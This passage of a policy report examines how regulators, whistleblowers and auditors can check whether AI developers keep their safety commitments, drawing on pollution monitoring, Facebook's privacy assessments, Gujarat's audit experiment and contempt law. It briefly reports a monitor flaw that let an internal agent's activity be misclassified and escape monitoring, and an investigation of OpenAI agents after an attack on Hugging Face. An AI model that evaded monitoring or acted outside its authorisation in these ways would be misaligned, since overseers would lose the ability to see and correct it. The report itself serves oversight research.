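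Government officials may have helped the factories. They have a reason to, because a county that breaks the limit faces stricter permits for its industry, and its state and local governments can lose federal highway money. Zou found that local governments in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely to issue public air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days. The warnings might have had a real benefit, but the monitor then recorded unusually clean air.

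Zou concludes that polluters mainly cut back on monitored days and did not compensate by polluting more on others, so the known dates did produce some cleaner air. But a county could pass because of these brief reductions while its residents breathed dirtier air on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The EPA accepted this weakness partly to save money. It estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement. A random schedule would have made the dates harder to anticipate, but it would have added administrative costs that the agency also wanted to avoid.

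Even continuous monitoring can fail if the monitored party controls the equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A missing reading can look like an equipment failure, so investigators have to look for patterns in the missing readings as well as the recorded ones.

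AI developers also know in advance when much of their monitoring will happen. California requires a transparency report at each release and a summary of internal-use risks, usually every three months. A team might test carefully for those documents and less carefully on models that staff use in between. A regulator with the necessary power could request logs from randomly chosen past days, when it would be too late for the team to change its conduct. Record-keeping rules would have to prevent staff from deleting the logs before then.

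### Demands for information

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers to obtain information from a developer than SB 53 does. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and can demand the documentation that the act requires a provider to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request.

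A provider that ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks as large a fine as one that breaches its safety duties. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026. The Commission can use a request simply to find out whether a provider is following the rules, without accusing it of a breach.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An evaluation could reveal problems that the records don't show. If a developer ran every promised test but used poor questions, its files would look complete, but an outside expert could find what the tests missed by using better questions.

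SB 53 gives California no comparable right to test a model. The attorney general can subpoena records, as his office has done with OpenAI, but generally only when he has something to investigate.

Even when a regulator has broad power to demand information, the company controls much of the answer, because its own staff search the files and the regulator may not know that a document exists. The AI Office can fine a provider for an incomplete reply only if it learns what the provider left out. An employee could help by telling the office which file to ask for.

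### Insiders who come forward

Employees expose a substantial share of the corporate fraud that becomes public. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not rely on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets.

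In a 2007 working version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The SEC revealed only 6 percent. Before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate accounting, people and organisations with an explicit mandate to find fraud discovered 35 percent of cases. Afterwards they discovered slightly more than half. Official monitoring can therefore improve, but even after the reform, others discovered nearly half of the cases.

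These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, and the number that went undetected is unknown. Fraud also leaves financial records that investors, auditors and tax authorities have reasons to examine, but few people outside an AI developer would ever see the records of its tests for whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Employees are therefore probably more important for exposing breaches of AI safety commitments than for exposing fraud, although nobody has comparable figures for AI.

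Whistleblowers often have little to gain. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' finding that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". Employees who could bring a *qui tam* suit were an exception, because a private person who sues over a fraud against the government in this way can keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced who detected fraud without increasing frivolous suits, and they favoured extending them to other corporate fraud.

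SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate the problem, and it may not retaliate against an employee who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the statute or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

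Because a breach of the framework counts as a violation, a member of the invented developer's biosecurity team who knew about the skipped test could report it without showing that the model was dangerous. If the company had run the promised test but the test was useless, there might be no violation to report. The employee would then have to rely on the second ground, which requires reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger. That is harder to establish when the only test is poor.

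Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports without identifying the people who made them.

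SB 53's whistleblower protection has significant gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the biosecurity tester but perhaps not a software engineer who noticed the missing result by chance. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation to the government. SB 53 doesn't cover outside contractors, and it doesn't protect employees for talking to journalists, who exposed as many of the frauds in the 2007 figures as auditors did.

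An anonymous channel does not guarantee anonymity. If only four people knew that nobody had run the test, managers could guess who had reported it. A reward might persuade one of them to take that risk, particularly someone with a promising career and valuable shares to lose. It might also attract weak claims, although the *qui tam* evidence suggests that this is a smaller problem than critics might expect.

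### What outsiders can learn from public material

Anyone can read a company's blog posts, safety reports and policies, and comparing them can reveal a good deal, as Zhu's study of revised frameworks showed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such material to assess 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. These commitments are separate from the White House accord of September 2026.

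The researchers drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments. One indicator was whether a company had commissioned outside red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They initially agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

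The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Apple, which signed in July 2024, months after the others, scored 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 received no points for this commitment, and none received more than two of the three available. The average score is 17 percent in the paper's summary but 22.9 percent in its results section. The higher figure can't be right, because the average would be only 20.8 percent even if the other five companies had each earned two points.

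A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies chose to disclose about themselves and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company would score zero if it kept excellent security secret, and could score well by describing ordinary security in detail.

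High scores need similar caution. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2 percent, but many companies earned those points because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did averaged 83.9 percent. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment didn't say what protecting children required, so the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

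The study therefore measures disclosure better than compliance. It also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company might have tested its models in the same way without making any promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report their progress, for instance six months after signing.

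More disclosure would not solve the problem for every commitment. A detailed public account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The questions that best test a model's ability to help with biological weapons may also be dangerous to publish. Checking commitments like these requires someone who can see the evidence without making it public.

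## Audits of whether commitments are kept

An auditor checks a company's conduct against a stated standard, and can examine evidence the company keeps secret and tell outsiders the conclusion. Their trust in an audit should depend on what the auditor could see and whether the auditor had a reason to overlook violations.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

A model evaluation measures a property of an AI model, such as how many questions about biological weapons it answers correctly. An evaluator could do this well for the invented developer without learning whether the developer ran its own promised test before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for the separate task of confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes would verify what a company says about safety and security and also evaluate the company's systems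 and practices against relevant standards.

A certificate states that an organisation met a standard when someone last checked. Even if the check was a thorough audit, outsiders rarely see the report. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that technology companies advertise security certifications but show the audit reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

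Some outside assessments start from a written assertion by the company's managers that they have suitable controls. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that assertion is fair. The opinion may rest on real testing, or mostly on documents and explanations that the managers supplied. Because the managers decide what to assert, a problem they leave out may never come up.

The name of an exercise does not reliably indicate how rigorous it is. Homewood and colleagues call their proposal a "review" because "audit" usually implies a legal obligation, more formal procedures and greater assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" even for their least demanding level, at which auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count this as an audit.

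An auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure or whether the procedure worked. Homewood and colleagues call the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. Under the checkable version of the invented commitment, a compliance reviewer would look for the signed test results, and an adequacy reviewer would ask whether the 200 questions are a good test.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry association for frontier AI safety, draws a related distinction between confirmatory and robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, for example by repeating the tests. A robustness assessment examines the same safety claim by different methods. Volkswagen's cars would have passed a confirmatory assessment, since their emissions were low whenever anyone repeated the official test.

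### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled, and the consent order became final in August 2012. The order banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a comprehensive privacy programme. An outside professional had to assess that programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), a Big Four accounting firm, to do the assessments.

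In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". During that period, in December 2015, a newspaper had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data on millions of Facebook users. An app developer had collected the data from people who took his personality quiz and from their friends, most of whom had never used the app. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

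In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that people were wrong to call such reports audits. The orders required only "assessments", and an assessor could rely heavily on what the company's management asserted. PwC's opinions on Facebook, for example, addressed management's assertion that the company had set up the programme the order required. An assessor working this way could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for dealing with app developers without finding out what data the developers took. Gray worked from public versions of the reports with many passages blacked out, so she could not see everything the assessors had tested.

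The FTC confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook, days after newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account. By then, Facebook had been under outside assessment for five years. In July 2019 the agency alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about whether apps their friends used could collect their data. It also alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access and enforced its rules inconsistently, depending in part on how much money a developer brought in. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty, so the allegations never went to trial.

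The 2019 settlement also requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. It bars Facebook from misleading the assessor and allows the FTC to remove the assessor. These changes address much of what Gray criticised, but Facebook still hires and pays the assessor.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of removing that dependence in a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

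Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence over an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

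The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the others in the existing system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
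- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They visited without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling auditors that this might happen. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. In the re-checks, 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that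 auditors favoured figures just under the limit because these attract less attention than very low ones.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors, because when the same firm worked under both sets of rules at once, it reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of the particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

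Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. About a tenth of the plants in the study had lost their water or electricity at least once in the previous year. More truthful audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

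The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks alone would do little if auditors still won business by being lenient. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice over who audits whom.

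An AI developer's past conduct is harder to re-check than a factory's emissions, which someone can measure again ten days later. A second auditor could rerun the invented developer's 200 questions if the company had stored the exact model and settings. But to check what happened at the meeting where a manager overruled the biosecurity team, the auditor would have to rely on minutes, messages and people's memories.

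### What developers promise about audits

SB 53 holds large developers to any outside audit they promise in their frameworks, but few have promised much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who work for the company but check other teams.

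The median score on governance, the category that includes audits, was 20 percent. A company that copied the best governance practice from each of its rivals would have scored 75 percent, so most developers were well behind what at least one competitor had already promised. However, Stelling and colleagues scored the written frameworks, and a company might use internal auditors without mentioning them there.

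Existing promises of outside checks are limited. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks, and OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic planned a review about once a year, covering only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

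That restriction is defensible, because an auditor can check records to see whether staff followed a procedure, while experts still disagree about how to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. But it also means that a test could pass the review even if it fails to detect a dangerous ability. Someone who reads only that an outside party has reviewed Anthropic's compliance could easily miss this.

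### What an auditor would need to see

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and observations of people at work. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves.

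They then describe three designs for a review. In the minimalist one, a Big Four firm would look only at structural sources, at a time the company chooses. The company would announce that a review happened and delay nothing, whatever the reviewer found. A more ambitious yearly review would bring in an organisation that specialises in testing AI models, such as METR, and also draw on procedural documents and staff interviews. The company would publish the overall result and delay certain actions, such as releases, until it complied in a few key areas. A comprehensive review would use all four tiers and end with a public summary.

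A minimalist reviewer would probably miss the invented developer's skipped test. Board minutes might show that the company had a head of biosecurity and a testing policy, but the test's absence would show up in files the reviewer never opened. Homewood and colleagues accept that structural evidence gives limited assurance, but consider this design a reasonable option for a company's first review. It may help the company prepare for a better one. The public would learn very little from the review, and announcing it could easily become cosmetic compliance.

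Interviews would make the skipped test much easier to find. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Others stay silent because they fear retaliation or would lose money if a release were delayed. A reviewer might hear about the missing test by interviewing the biosecurity team privately, but might not if the team's manager sat in.

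A reviewer first has to turn the framework into questions that can be answered. One method is to list controls, which are specific measures that someone can mark as present or absent. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two people to monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. A company that writes its own controls could reduce a demanding promise to a list of easy tasks, much as Facebook's managers could shape the assertion that PwC examined. If the wording is too vague to test, the reviewer can at least report that nobody could tell whether the company had complied.

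Brundage and colleagues organise their proposal by how much confidence an audit provides. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) adds to the access auditors have at the level below. They describe their cost estimates as loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | What auditors can see | Time and rough cost | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an external interface, plus some internal documents about it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
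| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, more of the models' inner workings, and staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden models and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, and any system, process or decision they choose to examine | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
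| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company, computing hardware, and facilities they can inspect at short notice | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

At AAL-1, an auditor might notice that the invented developer's files contain no biological weapons test, but would probably accept a false passing result if someone had logged one. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests and could expose the false result if the sample included that test. They would also check that the model they examined was the one customers were using.

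Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that if investment began soon, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. So for now, no available audit would reliably catch a developer determined to deceive its auditors.

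An audit can be accurate about one model but misleading about the company. If a developer runs its best safeguards on its main product while staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions, an audit of the product alone would miss the greater risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new tool or a looser filter can quickly make a model more dangerous.

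### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees have, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators could examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to give a specific reason.

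METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In one, changing a software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, so the agent was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

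The second engagement followed the attack on Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, but they could ask how OpenAI had assembled its records and request a fuller set. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

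The first engagement looked for weaknesses in a safeguard and the second reconstructed an incident, so neither audited a whole safety framework. Charnock and colleagues likewise want embedded evaluators to start with agent monitoring, the restrictions on agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. Evaluators with this access could find out whether a safeguard works, which procedural auditors often can't. They would still have to compare their findings with the company's commitments to show that it had kept them.

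Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluators would control the rest and say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but would also let it suppress the reports the public most needed to see.

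### Audit laws and pledges

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers, starting in 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed the clause in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Without it, no independent party routinely checks for breaches before the attorney general investigates.

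Illinois's SB 315 includes the kind of audit requirement that California dropped. From 2028, large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the section of the law that requires a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The audit clause itself concerns compliance, so an auditor could approve a company that follows a weak framework. An Illinois audit might also help enforcers elsewhere. If a company used the same framework in both states and the auditor found a breach, California's attorney general would have a much better idea of which records to demand.

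California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors and may make it easier to tell a competent auditor from a poor one. They don't require audits, so demand will have to come from elsewhere, such as customers, insurers or Illinois. The EU's code of practice requires independent outside evaluators for model evaluations, but testing a company's models does not by itself audit the company's conduct.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for a credible embedded assessment, and other organisations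 have proposed methods for further pilots.

This is progress on how the arrangement should work, but it is weaker evidence that the companies are keeping their pledges, because the METR and Redwood engagements predate them. Like the terms of the White House accord, the pledges would become enforceable under SB 53 only if a company copied them into its framework.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

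For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, an AAL-1 audit at the top of the estimated range would cost about 0.12 percent of revenue. Developers may object to the price, but the larger burden may be the time their engineers, lawyers and managers spend on the audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest fixing obvious problems in an internal review beforehand and appointing one person to deal with the reviewers. They accept that smaller companies may be unable to afford a review, which is a reason to limit any legal duty to large ones.

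Even a large company may see little reason to volunteer for an audit. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, and it might reveal a violation. Brundage and colleagues also point out that if only careful companies pay for audits, they bear a cost that their rivals avoid. Requiring audits of every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because an auditor might leak a model's weights or the details of a security system. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Other industries with dangerous or valuable secrets still admit inspectors. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, for example, its staff work in a lockable office and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Charnock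 and colleagues argue that on-site testing can be safer than remote testing, since the developer doesn't have to expose access credentials over the internet. They also suggest making evaluators wait before joining a competitor. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it, because evaluators will still remember what they saw.

Some companies may worry more about what an auditor writes down than about theft. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer could likewise have its own audit used against it, but an audit that could never produce embarrassing evidence would be of little use to an enforcer. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle demands for such reports, but concede that developers will have to accept much of this risk.

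The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve quickly. Homewood and colleagues judge that the Big Four accounting firms have long done compliance work but know little about frontier AI, while organisations such as METR have the technical knowledge but had never done a compliance review. The two could work together, although employees might not know who was responsible for what. Specialists who spend months inside one company also have less time to test other companies' models before release. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives the profession some time to grow.

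The scarcity of AI specialists also makes Gujarat's reforms harder to copy. In the experiment's first year the researchers could draw on 42 audit firms, whereas a random draw among a handful of AI specialists would often pick one that already worked for the developer. Central payment doesn't need a large pool, and Brundage and colleagues say that from AAL-3 upwards the money must come from someone other than the company under audit. Re-checks might also be practical, because a second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on stored copies of the models instead of repeating the whole audit. The first team would not know in advance which fifth.

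## Contempt: proving that a court order was broken

Contempt is a court's finding that someone subject to its order disobeyed it. If an auditor discovered that the invented developer had skipped its biological weapons test, the developer might owe a penalty under SB 53, but it would not be in contempt, because no judge had ordered it to run the test. The attorney general would first have to sue and win an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Contempt would become possible only if the developer then skipped another test.

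### How a settlement becomes a court order

A lawsuit settlement is a contract, so if one party breaks it, the other usually has to sue again. The parties can avoid this by asking the judge to adopt their terms as a court order. A party that later breaks the terms is then disobeying the judge. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* notes that companies in competition cases can come under long and detailed injunctions through settlements with the federal government as well as trials.

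An agency can also turn a settlement into an order without involving a judge, but breaking that order isn't contempt of court. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook was an agency order, so the government responded to the alleged breach by seeking civil penalties.

A federal judge also can't order a developer to "comply with your safety framework". Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe what it forbids or requires without referring to another document. Someone therefore has to write the relevant promises into the order and make the vague ones precise. The promises then become harder to change, because the developer can rewrite its own framework but needs a court to change the injunction.

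### Coercion, compensation and punishment

A judge can use contempt to make a party obey an order, to compensate someone for losses the disobedience caused, or to punish the party. Coercion and compensation are civil, and a judge can order them after an ordinary hearing. Punishment is criminal contempt, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, if the penalty is serious, a jury.

A judge can't avoid those protections by calling a punishment civil. In 1989 a Virginia court ordered a miners' union to stop unlawful strike activities. The union disobeyed, and the judge fined it and announced that it would be fined for any future breach. According to the summary of *Int'l Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Bagwell* (1994), he then imposed more than $64 million in fines that he called coercive and civil. Blackmun (1994) wrote for the Supreme Court that the fines were criminal and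 that the union should have had a jury trial. Announcing the fines in advance did not make them coercive, since criminal penalties are also announced in advance. Once the union had broken the order, it could do nothing to reduce what it owed.

A fine that grows each day until the party obeys is coercive, because the party can end it by obeying, which lawyers call purging the contempt. Suppose a judge had ordered the invented developer to test every model before release, and it released one untested. A fine of $100,000 a day until the developer ran the test or withdrew the model would be coercive, while a single fine of $10 million for releasing it would be a punishment. Compensation would rarely be relevant, because a skipped test may not have caused anyone a loss.

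### What the accuser has to prove

To establish civil contempt in a federal court, the accuser must show that a specific and definite order existed, that the accused knew about it, and that the accused failed to take all reasonable steps within its power to comply. Knowledge is rarely disputed when the accused company was a party to the case. The accuser needs clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not" but a looser one than proof beyond reasonable doubt. English courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt even for civil contempt. California's state courts generally do too, so an injunction the attorney general won in San Francisco Superior Court could be harder to enforce through contempt than a federal one.

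A mostly clear order can still leave room for argument about whether it covers a particular act. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019, a bankruptcy order had freed an Oregon man from his earlier debts. As Willamette Law Online's *Taggart v. Lorenzen, Executor of the Estate Of Brown* (2019) recounts, a state court then ordered him to pay legal fees in a business dispute that had begun before the bankruptcy. His opponents said they had believed in good faith that the bankruptcy order did not cover those fees.

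The law firm Locke Lord (2019) explains that the Supreme Court rejected both tests lower courts had used to decide whether a creditor was in contempt of a bankruptcy court's order. One excused creditors who sincerely believed they were obeying the order, and the other held them strictly liable. The justices unanimously held that a court may find a creditor in civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred its conduct. They drew this test from older law on injunctions, so courts also apply it outside bankruptcy.

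The test is mostly objective. A company's sincere belief that it was complying won't protect it if that belief was unreasonable, but a reasonable interpretation held in good faith can be a defence. Good faith can also persuade a judge to impose a lighter sanction. The accuser therefore has to do more than show that its reading of the order is the better one. OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity clause that applied to GPT-5.3-Codex was less natural than its critics', but it might still have raised a fair doubt if the clause had been part of an injunction.

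Federal courts in California also accept a defence of substantial compliance, which excuses a few technical violations by a party that made every reasonable effort to obey. A developer that tested 49 of its 50 models and missed one through a clerical error might rely on this. The defence would be much weaker if the untested model was the most capable, and a judge could rule out the defence in advance by making each release a separate duty.

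### Apple's response to an injunction

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple took a commission, usually 30 percent, on digital purchases inside apps and banned developers from directing customers to other ways of paying. In September 2021, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that the ban broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state later used against OpenAI.

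Her injunction was only 75 words long, according to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). It barred Apple from prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action that direct customers to purchasing mechanisms" besides Apple's own. It did not mention commissions on those purchases, because Apple had never allowed them.

Apple lost its main appeal in April 2023 and began to consider how to comply. *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), the opinion of the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states), describes two proposals that Apple examined. Under the first, Apple would charge no commission on outside purchases but would restrict what developers' links could say, what they looked like and where they appeared. Under the second, it would drop most of those restrictions and charge 27 percent. After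 studying how each would affect its revenue, Apple combined the 27 percent commission with the restrictions from the first proposal.

Apple had reached 27 percent by taking 3 points off its usual commission for the cost of processing payments, although it knew that developers would pay more than that. If processing cost a developer 5 percent, the developer would pay $30 on a $100 purchase made through Apple's system and $32 on one made elsewhere. Apple also expected some customers to give up when a link took them to a less convenient website, and it calculated how many would have to do so before links became unprofitable for developers.

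The new rules took effect on 16 January 2024, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear the original case. Apple filed a notice telling Gonzalez Rogers that it had complied, and two months later Epic asked her to enforce the injunction. She heard seven witnesses over six days that May and came to suspect that Apple was withholding information about its decision and had constructed its justification for the court. She ordered Apple to produce all its documents about how it made the decision. Apple claimed that many of them were confidential legal advice, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims.

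The documents undermined Apple's explanation. Apple had said it based its commission on a consultants' report, but the report was dated January 2024, and the records suggested that Apple had picked the rate in July 2023. Other records showed staff discussing how to make a warning screen "scarier" for customers who clicked on an outside link. Gonzalez Rogers heard five more witnesses in February 2025 and found no evidence that any developer had chosen to use the links and pay the 27 percent commission.

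On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt. She lifted most of its restrictions on links and permanently banned it from charging any commission on outside purchases. She also referred the company and one of its officers to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt proceedings, Courthouse News reported.

### Obeying the letter and defeating the purpose

Apple's plan is a good example of what McBarnet calls creative compliance. The company had removed the ban that the injunction named and could point out that the remaining text contained nothing about fees. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025, but its reasoning differed for different parts of the plan.

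Two of the restrictions violated the literal wording of the injunction. The injunction protected both "buttons" and "links", but Apple allowed only a "plain button" whose background had to match the page, which made the button invisible. Apple also limited developers to five templates, which excluded the "other calls to action" that the injunction protected.

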